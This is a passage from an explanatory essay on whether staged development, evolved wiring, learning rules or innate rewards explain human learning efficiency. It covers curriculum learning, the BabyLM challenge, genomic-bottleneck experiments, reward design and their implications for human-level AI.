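The 1997 experiments tested only staged data. *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (Rohde and Plaut, 1999) extended the conclusion to limited memory. Neither restriction was necessary, and both hindered learning more as the languages became more like English. These results refute the claim that such a network must start small. They are weaker evidence about children, whose memory is limited whether or not that helps them learn grammar.

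### Ordered, reversed and random training

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues revived staged data in 2009 under the name curriculum learning, and many other researchers then reported gains. *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* (2019), for example, found that training on easy images before hard ones made image recognition more accurate, with most of the effect at the start of training. Other researchers found that training from hard to easy worked just as well.

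Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, set out to resolve the conflict by training more than 25,000 networks. They ranked each image by how reliably networks that hadn't trained on it could classify it. A pacing function then set how many images were available at each step. In its simplest form, the number grows in a straight line:

g(t) = N × [b + (1 − b) × t / (aT)] until step aT, and N after that

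Here N is the total number of images, T is the number of training steps, b is the share of images available at the start, and a is the fraction of training after which all images are available. With 50,000 images, b = 0.2 and a = 0.8, the network starts with 10,000 images, has 35,000 halfway through training, and has all of them after 80% of the steps.

The team combined 180 pacing functions with three orders: easy first, hard first and random. The random order is the important control. Like the easy-first order, it starts with few images and adds more, so any advantage of easy-first over random must come from the order itself.

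The order of training examples made no difference on two standard sets of small photographs with ordinary training times. Many schedules beat the average of ordinary training, but the best of 180 schedules will look good by luck. The team therefore also ran ordinary training 540 times, in 180 groups of three, and kept the best group. No schedule did significantly better than that group.

Order did help in two situations. When the team cut training from 17,600 steps to 1,760 or 352, networks trained on easy examples first did better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was larger with fewer steps. Easy-first networks also did much better when the team scrambled 20% to 80% of the labels, but the best schedules mostly kept the mislabelled images out of training, so the gain came more from discarding bad data than from learning in stages.

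Wu and colleagues also found that similar networks learned the same images early and the same images late, even when the images were presented in random order. This supports Rohde and Plaut's explanation on a different task. Networks seem to get much of the benefit of sorted material even when no teacher sorts it.

The short training runs may be closer to a child's experience, because a child hears most sentences only once. In this experiment, 352 steps were about one pass through the images. The negative results for long training are therefore weak evidence against a benefit in children.

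### Schedules in large language models

Most of the experiments so far are old, and they used far smaller models than today's language models. Wu and colleagues described curricula as standard practice for large text models because GPT-3 and T5 drew more heavily on some sources of text than others, but that doesn't require any particular order.

Developers have since adopted schedules that change the data as training proceeds. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on its Qwen3 models describes three stages of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The models started with general text, then trained on a larger share of science, code and reasoning, and finished with long documents and a wider context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

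The widening window resembles Elman's growing memory, but developers use it mainly because processing long passages takes a lot of computation. They also save the best material for last, which is different from starting with the easiest. To get evidence that starting small helps, they would have to train a second model on the same text in shuffled order, with the long window from the beginning, and a full-size run is too expensive to repeat casually.

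### Training on as many words as a child hears

The BabyLM challenge allows comparisons that take less computing. Since 2023, its organisers have invited teams to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), one aim is to find out which features of human learning, including innate biases, matter for acquiring language efficiently.

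One of the main tests is BLiMP, which consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Other tests measure how well a model learns tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Curricula were the most popular approach in the first round and again in the second. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that 13 of the 31 teams in the first round tried one. They sorted sentences by length, rarity of words or grammatical complexity, enlarged the vocabulary step by step, or made the training task gradually harder. Most attempts brought no consistent improvement, though one did bring a significant gain. The winners changed something else:

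| Round and word limit | Winning model | Main change | Average score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 100 million | ELC-BERT | Architecture | 74 | 60 |
| 2023, 10 million | ELC-BERT | Architecture | 66 | 50 |
| 2024, 100 million | GPT-BERT | Training objective | 75.7 | 64.8 |
| 2024, 10 million | GPT-BERT | Training objective | 70.4 | 61.6 |

The two rounds used different sets of tests, so their scores aren't comparable. In ELC-BERT, each layer receives a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers, instead of only the output of the layer just before it. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. ELC-BERT scored 85% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words. Llama 2, a much larger model trained on about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), scored 84%.

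*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) fits a statistical model to the scores to estimate what each approach contributed. A new training objective was associated with a gain of 4.5 points, a new dataset with 4.8 and a new architecture with 3.5. A curriculum was associated with a loss of 3.6 points, just short of statistical significance. Teams chose their own methods, so weaker teams may have been more likely to pick curricula.

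*CLIMB* (2023) avoids that problem by comparing three kinds of curriculum with the same team's model trained without one. The first limited the early vocabulary, the second changed the order of the sentences, and the third began with the easier task of predicting a word's general class. None improved results consistently, although scores on a few tests rose slightly. Careful choice of the architecture and training settings did produce substantial gains over the organisers' baselines.

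One schedule from the second round did work fairly well. AntLM was trained for 6 passes through the text to predict the next word, then 60 to fill in missing words, then 6 more to predict the next word. It beat the baselines but scored lower than GPT-BERT, which mixed the two tasks throughout training. The benefit seems to have come mainly from training on both tasks rather than from alternating between them.

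The challenge is an imperfect test of whether children benefit from starting small, because the best models train on the same text many times. ELC-BERT made more than 450 passes through the 100 million words, for a total of at least 45 billion. Wu and colleagues found no benefit from order when training was long. A fairer test would allow each model a single pass, though scores would be much lower.

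Making the material more childlike hasn't been enough either. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes models that trained on conversation and then practised with rewards inspired by child development. The best model reached 56% on BLiMP, below the baseline's 72%. In the 2024 round, no model scored above 58.4% on a test of world knowledge where guessing gives 50%. Models that also trained on pictures failed to beat the baselines. Organisers have dropped the picture and interaction categories for 2026 and added a multilingual one, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026).

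### Blurred and low-contrast images

Staged learners have done better in vision. Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast world because their visual system is immature. Wu and colleagues did not test gradual changes in image resolution, so their negative result doesn't apply to them.

In 2018, Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues trained a network to recognise faces, first from blurred pictures and later from sharp ones. It recognised faces across a wider range of blur than a network trained only on sharp pictures, and its first layer combined information over larger areas of the picture. They wanted to explain why children who gain their sight through late cataract surgery often have lasting trouble with faces. These children begin with sharper vision than newborns do, and may never need to learn to combine information across the whole face.

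Some of this benefit could come simply from having seen blurred pictures, regardless of order. Training another network on the same pictures in reverse order would separate the two effects. Wu and colleagues ran a similar test with easy and hard images.

In 2025, Zejin Lu and colleagues imitated visual development more fully by changing the sharpness, contrast and colour of training images to follow measurements of human vision from infancy to adulthood. They called this a developmental visual diet. The resulting networks recognised distorted images more accurately and relied more on shape. Ordinary image-recognition networks rely heavily on texture, so they often label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant", while most people see a cat. Blur removes fine texture but leaves the outline, which probably pushes a network to rely on shape early in training.

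This is the best machine-learning evidence that an innate schedule could improve learning. Nobody has to sort the pictures, because an eye that matures slowly filters everything the infant sees. But the schedule mainly affects which features the network uses and how well it handles unusual images, so this doesn't show that a slow start would help a brain learn language or reasoning.

### Differences between networks and infants

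In nearly all of these experiments, the network has no control over its input, whereas a baby does. A baby's early bias toward face-like patterns leads it to look at faces often, and learning to crawl changes what it sees, so a biological schedule can alter the training data as well as the learner. Elman describes Turkewitz and Kenny's proposal that infants first learn the sizes of objects while they can focus only on things close by, when they don't yet have to account for objects looking smaller at a distance. They can learn that later, using the sizes they already know. A network that receives a fixed set of photographs can't benefit from a schedule in this way.

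Most networks also keep all their layers equally open to change, although the learning rate falls for all of them together during training. In a brain, some regions stop changing while others are still immature, so later regions can build on a stable input. Engineers can imitate this by freezing the early layers partway through training, but sorting sentences by length doesn't test it. The BabyLM results are therefore evidence mainly against staging the data, which genes don't control directly. They provide little evidence about whether it helps for regions to mature in sequence.

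Even a schedule that helps learning may not have evolved for that purpose. Elman mentions the common explanation that human infancy is long because walking upright narrowed the pelvis while brains grew larger, so babies have to be born with small, unfinished brains. He sees the benefit to learning as a possible additional reason. If the narrow pelvis is the main reason, an infant's blurred vision and short memory could be by-products of an unfinished brain, and the genome wouldn't need separate instructions for them.

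## Simulated evolution of wiring, learning rules and rewards

Experimenters chose most of the schedules in those training runs by hand. A program could instead search for good schedules, wiring, learning rules or reward functions by trying many versions and building on the best ones. The search then represents evolution, and each network's training, if it has any, represents learning within a lifetime. If the search can change only one part of the training program, experimenters can measure what that part can contribute by itself.

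### A small network that wires a large one

Shuvaev and colleagues built an artificial version of Zador's genomic bottleneck. A large network performs the task, and a much smaller network acts as its genome by generating its weights. Each neuron in the large network has a label, a string of ones and zeros that imitates the molecular tags on a real neuron. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. For recognising handwritten digits, the procedure was:

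1. The large network starts with random weights and trains briefly, on 10,000 images.
2. The small network trains to predict the resulting weights from the labels. It has too few parameters to memorise them, so it has to find regularities.
3. Its predictions become the large network's starting weights for the next generation.
4. The cycle repeats 500 times.
5. The small network generates the weights once more, and the team tests the large network on new images without training it further.

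The aim is to minimise

J = E₀ + λH

where E₀ is the large network's error before training, H is the size of the genome, and λ sets how heavily size counts. In practice, the team fixed the size and minimised the error. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on both of these tasks:

| Task | Parameters in large network | Parameters in genome | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
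|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 636,010 | 613 | 79% | 98% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 94% | 98% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 56% | 89% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 9,378 | 72% | 89% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 76% | 89% |

A network with 3.3 million parameters still played the video game BeamRider almost perfectly from the start after roughly 3,500-fold compression. Shuffling the weights in the digit network reduced its accuracy to chance, so their arrangement mattered.

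The genome gave the photograph network higher accuracy at the start but didn't make it learn faster. With further training, its accuracy rose along the same curve as an ordinary network's. In this experiment, the evolved wiring encoded part of the skill.

Whether the evolved wiring helped with a new task depended on what information it encoded. Wiring evolved for digits slowed learning to recognize pictures of clothes. Wiring evolved for photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the trained weights did, although the genome was 92 times smaller. With only the first layer transferred, the network reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data using the compressed version and 4.8 using the directly copied layer. Transferring only the last two layers was worse than starting with random weights, probably because those layers were specific to the original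 categories.

Compression also discouraged odd solutions. Ordinary networks often learned to move a simulated cheetah by making it tumble or slide on its back, while networks with 4.9-fold compression made it run normally. When the team increased gravity by half, both kinds did badly at first, but the compressed ones adapted much faster. This supports Zador's suspicion that a small genome can be useful as well as limiting. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the method to networks with loops and reports equal performance on two tasks with weights that vary along fewer dimensions.

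Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their search has an advantage real evolution lacks, because it copies what a network learned back into the genome. This affects how easily the search finds a good genome more than how much a genome of that size can hold. A bigger problem for counting bits is that the genome's size excludes the number of layers and the general pattern of connections, which the designers supplied. The compression also falls far short of the 600,000-fold gap between the human genome and a full list of synapses, although the team argues that the smallest possible genome for this scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

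### Wiring by cell identity

Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, used a more biological encoding. Each neuron has a level of activity for each of G genes, and a table states how strongly each pair of genes attracts or repels. The weights are

W = X O Yᵀ

where X holds the gene activity of the sending neurons, Y that of the receiving neurons, and O the attractions. If a sending neuron has activity 2 for one gene, a receiving neuron has activity 3 for another, and their attraction is 0.1, that pair adds 2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 to the weight. The search adjusts the gene activity and the attractions, never the weights themselves.

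Storing each neuron's gene activity separately saved few parameters. To match ordinary training, a one-layer digit-recognition network needed nine genes, which took 90% as many parameters as the network had weights. The team then made each gene's activity fade with distance from a centre, much like the chemical gradients that lay out the cortex, so each gene needed only three numbers per layer, regardless of the number of neurons. With this method, a larger network recognised over 80% of digits using a genome of roughly 160 parameters, 4,000 times smaller than its list of weights.

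However, a non-biological scheme that builds the weights by mixing fixed random patterns did about as well on the larger network. So the small genome partly reflects how easy the digit task is, and isn't good evidence that gene-like rules are especially efficient.

*Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a search closer to what the cell atlases suggest. In 2022, Christoph Stöckl, Dominik Lang and Wolfgang Maass evolved only the probabilities that neurons of one type connect to nearby neurons of another. The resulting networks of spiking neurons could perform some basic computations and control movement without learning.

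### Layouts that work with almost any weight

In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) tested how well a network's layout can perform without tuning its weights. Their search starts with sparse networks and repeatedly adds a neuron, adds a connection or changes how a neuron responds to its input. It tests each layout by giving every connection the same weight and trying six values for that weight between −2 and 2. It favours layouts that perform well on average and have few connections.

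In one task, a cart had to swing a pole upright and balance it. The best layout had 52 connections and scored 515 when they all shared one random weight, compared with 7 for an ordinary layout. With the best shared weight, the 52-connection layout scored 723. Training its weights individually raised that to 932, close to the ordinary layout's 918 after training. In digit recognition, a layout with 1,849 connections reached 92% accuracy with its best shared weight.

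The weights still mattered, since the pole score fell to 57 when every connection had its own random weight. This was mainly because the layout relies on consistent signs across connections. The search could also choose among unusual neuron responses, such as sine waves, so the neuron types were part of the solution. *Learning to Act through Evolution of Neural Diversity in Random Neural Networks* (2023) leaves the weights random and evolves only the neurons' properties. Its best simple version scored 892 on the pole task with 396 parameters.

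A genome that lists connections is practical for a worm or a pole-balancing network, but not for a mammal. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) has the same limitation because it finds a useful network inside a large random one by choosing which connections to keep, and recording that choice takes up to one bit per connection.

### Searches for learning rules

Instead of storing a skill, a genome can store a rule for acquiring it. One general Hebbian rule is

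Δw = η(A × pre × post + B × pre + C × post + D)

In 2020, Elias Najarro and Sebastian Risi evolved separate values of these five numbers for every connection. Simulated walkers started with random weights and learned to walk within a single lifetime. But if every connection has its own rule, the rules can encode a wiring plan. For example, a connection with a large D grows regardless of what the neurons do. Joachim Pedersen and Risi (2021) made connections share rules, which cut the genome from 61,440 numbers to 1,920. The walkers also coped better with changes to their bodies that hadn't occurred during evolution.

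Other searches look for reinforcement-learning rules. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) used the search to determine both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. A much larger search of this kind at Google DeepMind (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) produced DiscoRL, a rule that is itself a neural network. It takes an agent's rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets that the agent learns to match. During the search, a large population of agents, each in its own game, learns with the same rule. The search estimates how a small change to the rule would have affected their scores and adjusts the rule to improve them. Afterwards the rule stays fixed while new agents learn with it from scratch.

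The team discovered one version of the learning rule using 57 Atari games and tested it on two unfamiliar sets of games. It then added those sets to the search to produce a second version, Disco103, and tested both versions on three more games, including the puzzle Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that the rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and that more varied games produced better rules.

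Disco103 has 754,000 parameters, according to asystemoffields' *disco-torch*, a community version of the code. At four bytes each, they take up 3 megabytes, nearly all of the 3.2 megabytes estimated for the brain's specification. The search wasn't designed to find a small rule, so a much smaller one might work just as well.

The rule appears to transfer less well in independent tests. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained small agents for 4 million steps on six tasks. Agents trained with Disco103 beat those trained with DQN, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on only two tasks, both Atari games from the set used to discover the rule. DQN did better on the two non-Atari tasks, swinging up a jointed pendulum and landing a spacecraft. The agents were much smaller than DeepMind's, which may have put Disco103 at a disadvantage.

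Gaspard also discovered a new rule using sixteen randomly generated games. The rule did better than its random starting version on all 26 test games, including the six designed by people, but worse than DQN on those six.

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested Disco103 on agents learning alongside a partner. In a cooperative cooking game, agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 3.0 for agents trained with a hand-designed algorithm. The agents' networks also differed, so the learning rule may not explain the whole difference. In a short navigation experiment, the team's score rose even though the Disco103 agent did worse when paired with its partner's original, untrained version.

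### Why the best reward isn't fitness

In 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto separated two quantities that are easy to confuse. Fitness scores a whole life, while reward is the signal an agent learns from along the way. They defined the best reward function as the one whose learners end up with the highest average fitness:

R* = the R that maximises the average of F(life of a learner trained on R)

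Here F is fitness and the average covers the environments the learner might face. In one simulation, fitness depended on eating food from boxes, but the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function rewarded the agent for opening boxes even when they were empty, so it had already learned to open them when the food appeared.

A learner with unlimited time and foresight could do as well as possible with fitness as its reward, but a limited learner may need a reward that makes up for its limits. Suppose an animal lives on a line with positions numbered 0 to 4. A bush at position 0 provides 1 unit of food per step of eating, and a nut tree at position 4 provides 5. The animal starts at the bush and has 12 steps. At each step, it considers every two-step plan and takes the first step of the one with the most reward.

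If the only reward is food, eating twice at the bush is worth 2 and no two-step plan reaches the tree, so the animal stays at the bush and eats 12 units of food. If it also gets a reward of 2 for each step toward the smell of nuts, two steps toward the tree are worth 4, so it sets off. At the tree, eating twice is worth 10, while stepping away and back is worth only 2, so it stays. It spends four steps walking and eight eating, and gets 40 units of food.

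If approaching the smell earned a reward of 12, stepping away from the tree and back would be worth more than eating twice, so the animal would pace beside the tree and starve. Any reward between 1 and 10 works. An animal that could plan six steps ahead wouldn't need the extra reward, because it would see that walking to the tree and eating twice brings 10 units, compared with 6 at the bush.

If the animal can already smell nuts, the genome needs only a few bits to add this reward, enough to specify a number between 1 and 10.

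### How learning changes what evolution has to fix

In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan used a simple model to show that learning can guide evolution even though parents don't pass on what they learned. Each organism has 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, is useful. For each connection, a gene specifies "present", "absent" or "learnable". An organism has 1,000 trials, and on each it guesses the settings of its learnable connections at random. If it finds the useful combination with n trials left, its fitness is

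1 + 19n / 1,000

Without learning, an organism with 19 correct connections is no fitter than one with none, so evolution can find the right combination only by luck. With learning, each correct gene makes the search shorter. If all the fixed connections are correct, the average fitness is:

| Learnable connections | Combinations | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
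| 9 | 512 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 19.92 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.96 |

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, natural selection strongly favoured organisms with nine learnable connections over those with ten, but barely favoured organisms with one learnable connection over those with two. Wrong genes almost disappeared, but many connections stayed learnable because, once evolution had fixed enough of them to make learning quick, there was little selection pressure to fix the rest.

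That changes if mistakes are dangerous. Shuvaev and colleagues use a simple model of survival:

p(t + 1) = p(t) × [1 − α(1 − c(t))]

Here p is the chance that the animal is still alive, c is how often it acts correctly, and α is the danger of acting wrongly. An organism with two learnable connections makes three wrong guesses on average. If each wrong guess carries a 5% risk of death, about 13% of such organisms die before they find the answer, so selection would favour fixing those connections too. This fits escape reflexes, which an animal can't safely learn by trial and error.

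How much wiring the genome must specify also depends on the learning rule. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms guess at random, so 1,000 trials can replace only about ten bits of wiring. If each connection received its own error signal, one trial would be enough to correct all 20, and the genome wouldn't need to fix any. The organism must also recognise the right combination when it finds it. The model assumes this ability, but a real genome would have to encode it, probably as part of the reward function.

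### What each component gains for its bits

At four bytes per parameter, the sizes and gains are:

| Evolved component | Size | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring for digits, Shuvaev and colleagues | 8 kB | 10% to 94% before training |
| Wiring for digits, Barabási and colleagues | 0.6 kB | 10% to over 80% before training |
| Layout for the pole task, Gaier and Ha | 52 connections | 7 to 515 with a random shared weight |
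| Learning rule, Oh and colleagues | 3 MB | New agents learn many games about as well as with the best hand-designed rules, or better |
| Reward in the foraging example | One number and a smell detector | 12 to 40 units of food |

Dividing gain by size would be an unfair way to compare these examples, and it would favor rewards over learning rules. The digit wiring works for only one task, whereas the Disco103 learning rule works for many. The foraging example used for rewards is invented, and its animal already knows how to plan.

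The gain from an extra bit also depends on how many bits a component already has. In Shuvaev and colleagues' photograph experiment, the first 3,798 parameters raised accuracy 46 points above chance. The next 5,580 added 16 points, and another 5,580 added only 4. A genome with a fixed number of bits would work best if they were divided so that one more would help each component about equally, which probably means using all the components.

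No published study seems to have compared wiring, learning rules, rewards and timing under one bit budget. Even comparisons within a single component are rare. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe lack of comparisons among methods for discovering reinforcement-learning algorithms. Comparison is difficult partly because researchers count parameters, connections or rules, and leave out whatever the designer supplied. It can also require a lot of computation. A search can test innate wiring at birth, but it has to run a whole lifetime to test a learning rule, a reward or a schedule. According to Gaspard, DeepMind used 2,048 specialised processors for 60 hours to discover Disco103.

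A fair study could start with a plain default for every component: random wiring, a simple three-factor rule, fitness as the reward and a constant schedule. Four searches would each improve a different component, and a fifth could divide its bits among all four. Every search would get the same number of simulated lifetimes and the same size limit, say 1, 10 or 100 kilobytes. The limit should cover the compressed length of everything that differs from the defaults, including any detectors that a reward needs.

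The researchers would then measure performance at birth and over a whole life, in environments that the search hadn't used. They should also vary how long the animals live and how quickly the environment changes, because longer lives shift the advantage from innate wiring to learning. In the fifth search, they could replace each evolved component with its default and see how much performance fell. Running each of the five searches ten times at each of three budgets makes 150 runs. If each run took 616 GPU-hours, as Gaspard's small search did, the total would be about 92,000 GPU-hours, which is expensive for a university but affordable for a large AI company.

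The result could still depend on the choice of environments. A drive for company would not help animals that lived alone, so some environments would need to contain other learners.

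## What each answer implies for the difficulty of human-level AI

AI companies don't have to fit a design into a genome, and they can train on text that people spent centuries writing. What the genome specifies about the brain therefore matters for AI only if it shows what engineers still lack. That could be a design, the money to train it, or a way to give the finished system acceptable aims. People who call human-level AI "hard" may mean any of these.

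Testing a design can take little compute even when exploiting it takes a lot. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gives these examples in the interview *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied with public estimates that companies like OpenAI spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments.

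Choosing an AI's aims is a separate problem from building its learning algorithm. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, gets a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Byrnes points out that if someone swapped the two signs, the same program would become very good at losing.

### If the missing part is a learning rule

The argument for sudden progress goes like this:

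1. People learn more from less data than machines do, mainly because their brains use a better learning rule.
2. The rule is short.
3. Once somebody finds it, engineers can write it down and test it on hardware they already have.
4. So one discovery could remove most of the difficulty.

Sutskever comes closest to this view. He thinks current models generalise much worse than people, and he compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. In his comparison, another student practises for only 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career.

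Sutskever uses the age of a skill to separate inherited knowledge from an inherited ability to learn. Our ancestors needed vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution may have built in a lot of help with them. Mathematics and programming are too recent for that, yet people learn them reliably. He concludes that people "might just have better machine learning, period".

This is a good argument against an innate mathematics module, but traits that evolved for other purposes can still help with mathematics. A large cortex or a liking for puzzles would help with algebra even if the learning rule were ordinary. Sutskever also says that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours because they can sense, without a teacher, how badly they are doing. He suspects that emotions hard-coded by evolution shape this sense, which would mean it depends partly on innate rewards.

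A short rule may still be hard to find. There are about 10^481 possible strings of 200 bytes, the size assumed earlier for a learning rule. Researchers don't search blindly, but we can infer little from the rule's small size about when they will find it. Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. He also allowed that neurons may do more computing than people think, in which case the right rule could still take a lot of computation to run.

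Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, also thinks that good generalisation is missing. In *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025), he told Patel that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce the error, finds a solution to the problems the network has seen. He said nothing in the method favours a solution that also works on new problems. When a network does generalise well, he credits the researchers who kept adjusting it until it did.

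Sutton has already outlined the rest of the design. His agent would continually learn from experience a policy for choosing actions, a value function, a way of summarising its current situation, and a model of what its actions will lead to. The discovery he is waiting for would add to known methods, so it might bring less sudden progress than the argument implies.

### If the missing part is architecture

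Here the argument leads to gradual progress:

1. Brains do better than machines mainly because evolution found a better layout of regions, cell types and connections.
2. Engineers can try many layouts automatically and measure how well each one works.
3. A partly improved layout brings part of the gain, and enlarging a good layout brings more.
4. So search and scale should close the gap step by step.

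In his 2019 paper, Zador recommends optimising the architecture of artificial networks, since they use only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts. His best precedent is the convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern of connections at every position in an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately to recognise a cat on the left and a cat on the right. Marblestone told Patel about a newer project, based on the neuroscientist Doris Tsao's work, that aims to make a vision system that needs less training by building in assumptions, such as that objects are bounded by surfaces.

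Convolutional networks show that a better layout can help a great deal, but their designers based the idea partly on the visual system and did not find it by automatic search. Human evolution gives some support to the claim about enlarging a layout, because genes such as ARHGAP11B seem to add neurons without introducing a new principle.

Zador goes further and argues that only a machine structured like a brain can do what people do. He thinks that what we call general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities. A machine with a different structure would be like a plane, which flies faster than a bird but can't dive into the water for a fish. He expected that most of the work in reaching human intelligence would be in matching a mouse, and that the remaining step might be small. Sutton holds a similar view, but with a squirrel as the example.

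AI hasn't developed in that order. As Patel told Sutton, AI can solve difficult mathematics problems, which almost no animal can do, but it lacks the continual learning that all mammals have. Zador's 2019 judgement that networks couldn't approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning is out of date. He may still be right that animals depend on innate wiring, but machines have acquired some human abilities without it.

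### If the missing part is rewards

People have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from the reward answer. One argument makes human rewards unnecessary for capable AI:

1. Rewards determine what a learner pursues, while its learning rule, architecture and data determine how well it pursues it.
2. Most innate human rewards concern human needs, such as food, status and company.
3. So engineers can build a capable system without those rewards, but it won't have human-like motives.

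The other makes rewards necessary for learning as efficiently as people do:

1. People need little data because innate signals tell each part of the brain what to notice and predict.
2. Machines learn from only a few simple signals.
3. So machines will remain inefficient until engineers find substitutes for many of the brain's signals.

Byrnes accepts the argument that a system can be capable without having human-like motives. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he writes that the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. Such a system builds a model of the world and uses it to plan for reward. Programmers who built one could write any reward function into its source code. They would need some reward, since MuZero, another DeepMind game-playing program, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. Byrnes doesn't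 know what reward function would make the system care whether people live or die, and he thinks nobody else does either.

Marblestone sympathizes with both arguments. He thinks that AI researchers have neglected training signals and that better ones might make learning more efficient. But he told Patel that very powerful systems could probably do without most human rewards. They would need some curiosity and perhaps an interest in others, which he called "pretty minimal". A system that had already learned from text might need even less. He notes that language models learned language without the drive for eye contact that helps infants.

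These views are compatible if a few signals account for most human ability and hundreds more account for human motives. In that case, though, neglecting training signals is a bigger obstacle to giving AI good aims than to making it capable.

Sutskever recalled reading about a person who stopped feeling any emotion after brain damage. The person stayed articulate and did fine on tests, but took hours to choose socks and made very bad financial decisions. Losing emotion seemed to damage the person's competence too, but this is a single case recalled from memory, and the injury may have damaged more than emotion.

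How much innate signals help also depends on the learning rule. Suppose a child has to learn which of 1,024 features of a scene predicts what happens next. A learner that can rule out half the candidates with each example needs 10 examples, or 4 if an innate cue reduces the candidates to 16. A learner that can test only one feature at a time needs about 512 examples on average without the cue and about 8 with it. The cue therefore saves the first learner 6 examples and the second about 500. Engineers could make up for missing rewards with a better learning rule, or for a poor learning rule with better rewards.

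### If the missing part is timing

The argument from developmental timing is the least demanding:

1. The order and pace at which a learner's parts mature can improve what it learns, even if everything else stays the same.
2. Engineers can impose a schedule on almost any network.
3. So the gains lie in the training procedure and don't require a new learning rule or layout.

None of the researchers discussed here treats timing as the main answer. Marblestone comes closest, proposing loss functions that switch on at different ages. Experiments on starting small give weak support for the importance of timing in language and somewhat better support in vision.

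The argument implies much more work if a schedule helps only when the learner can act on the world, as a crawling infant does. A fixed collection of text would then be a poor substitute for a childhood. In a simulation running 100 times faster than real time, a 15-year childhood would take 55 days, but a robot in an ordinary house would need the full 15 years. Sutton points out that a digital mind could learn about the world once and engineers could then copy the result. Later systems would therefore cost very little, even if the first were slow to raise.

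Sutton and Sutskever have another reason to expect AI to need long experience. Sutton thinks the world is too big for anyone to teach a system every client's preferences and every company's habits in advance. Sutskever imagines releasing a system like a brilliant 15-year-old, which then learns to be a doctor or a programmer. Both describe learning on the job, which doesn't require capacities to mature in a set order.

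### What AI can do in late 2026

Developers use backpropagation to train today's leading language models, first on predicting the next piece of text and then with reinforcement learning. In the simple version of reinforcement learning that Sutskever describes, a model may take thousands of steps to reach a solution, and the solution's grade is then the training signal for every step. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that the transformer's design draws little from the brain.

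These methods have produced very high scores. In July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

Progress was even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can all solve. The best model scored 0.5% when the puzzles came out in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's context.

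So a machine doesn't need a brain-like layout, an undiscovered learning rule or human drives to do very well at hard mathematics. But these scores don't refute Sutskever, who never predicted that test results would stall. He thinks developers choose reinforcement learning tasks with the tests in mind, so models do better on tests than in ordinary work, which makes his claim hard to disprove with benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence against him than most benchmarks because its puzzles are meant to be new to the model, though training on similar puzzles could still have helped.

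Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was also sceptical in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he put AGI, AI with the full range of human abilities, at least a decade away and accused companies of exaggerating what their agents can do. Patel opened their interview by saying that Karpathy expected a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, so Karpathy's forecast depends more on how well AI handles open-ended work than on its mathematics scores.

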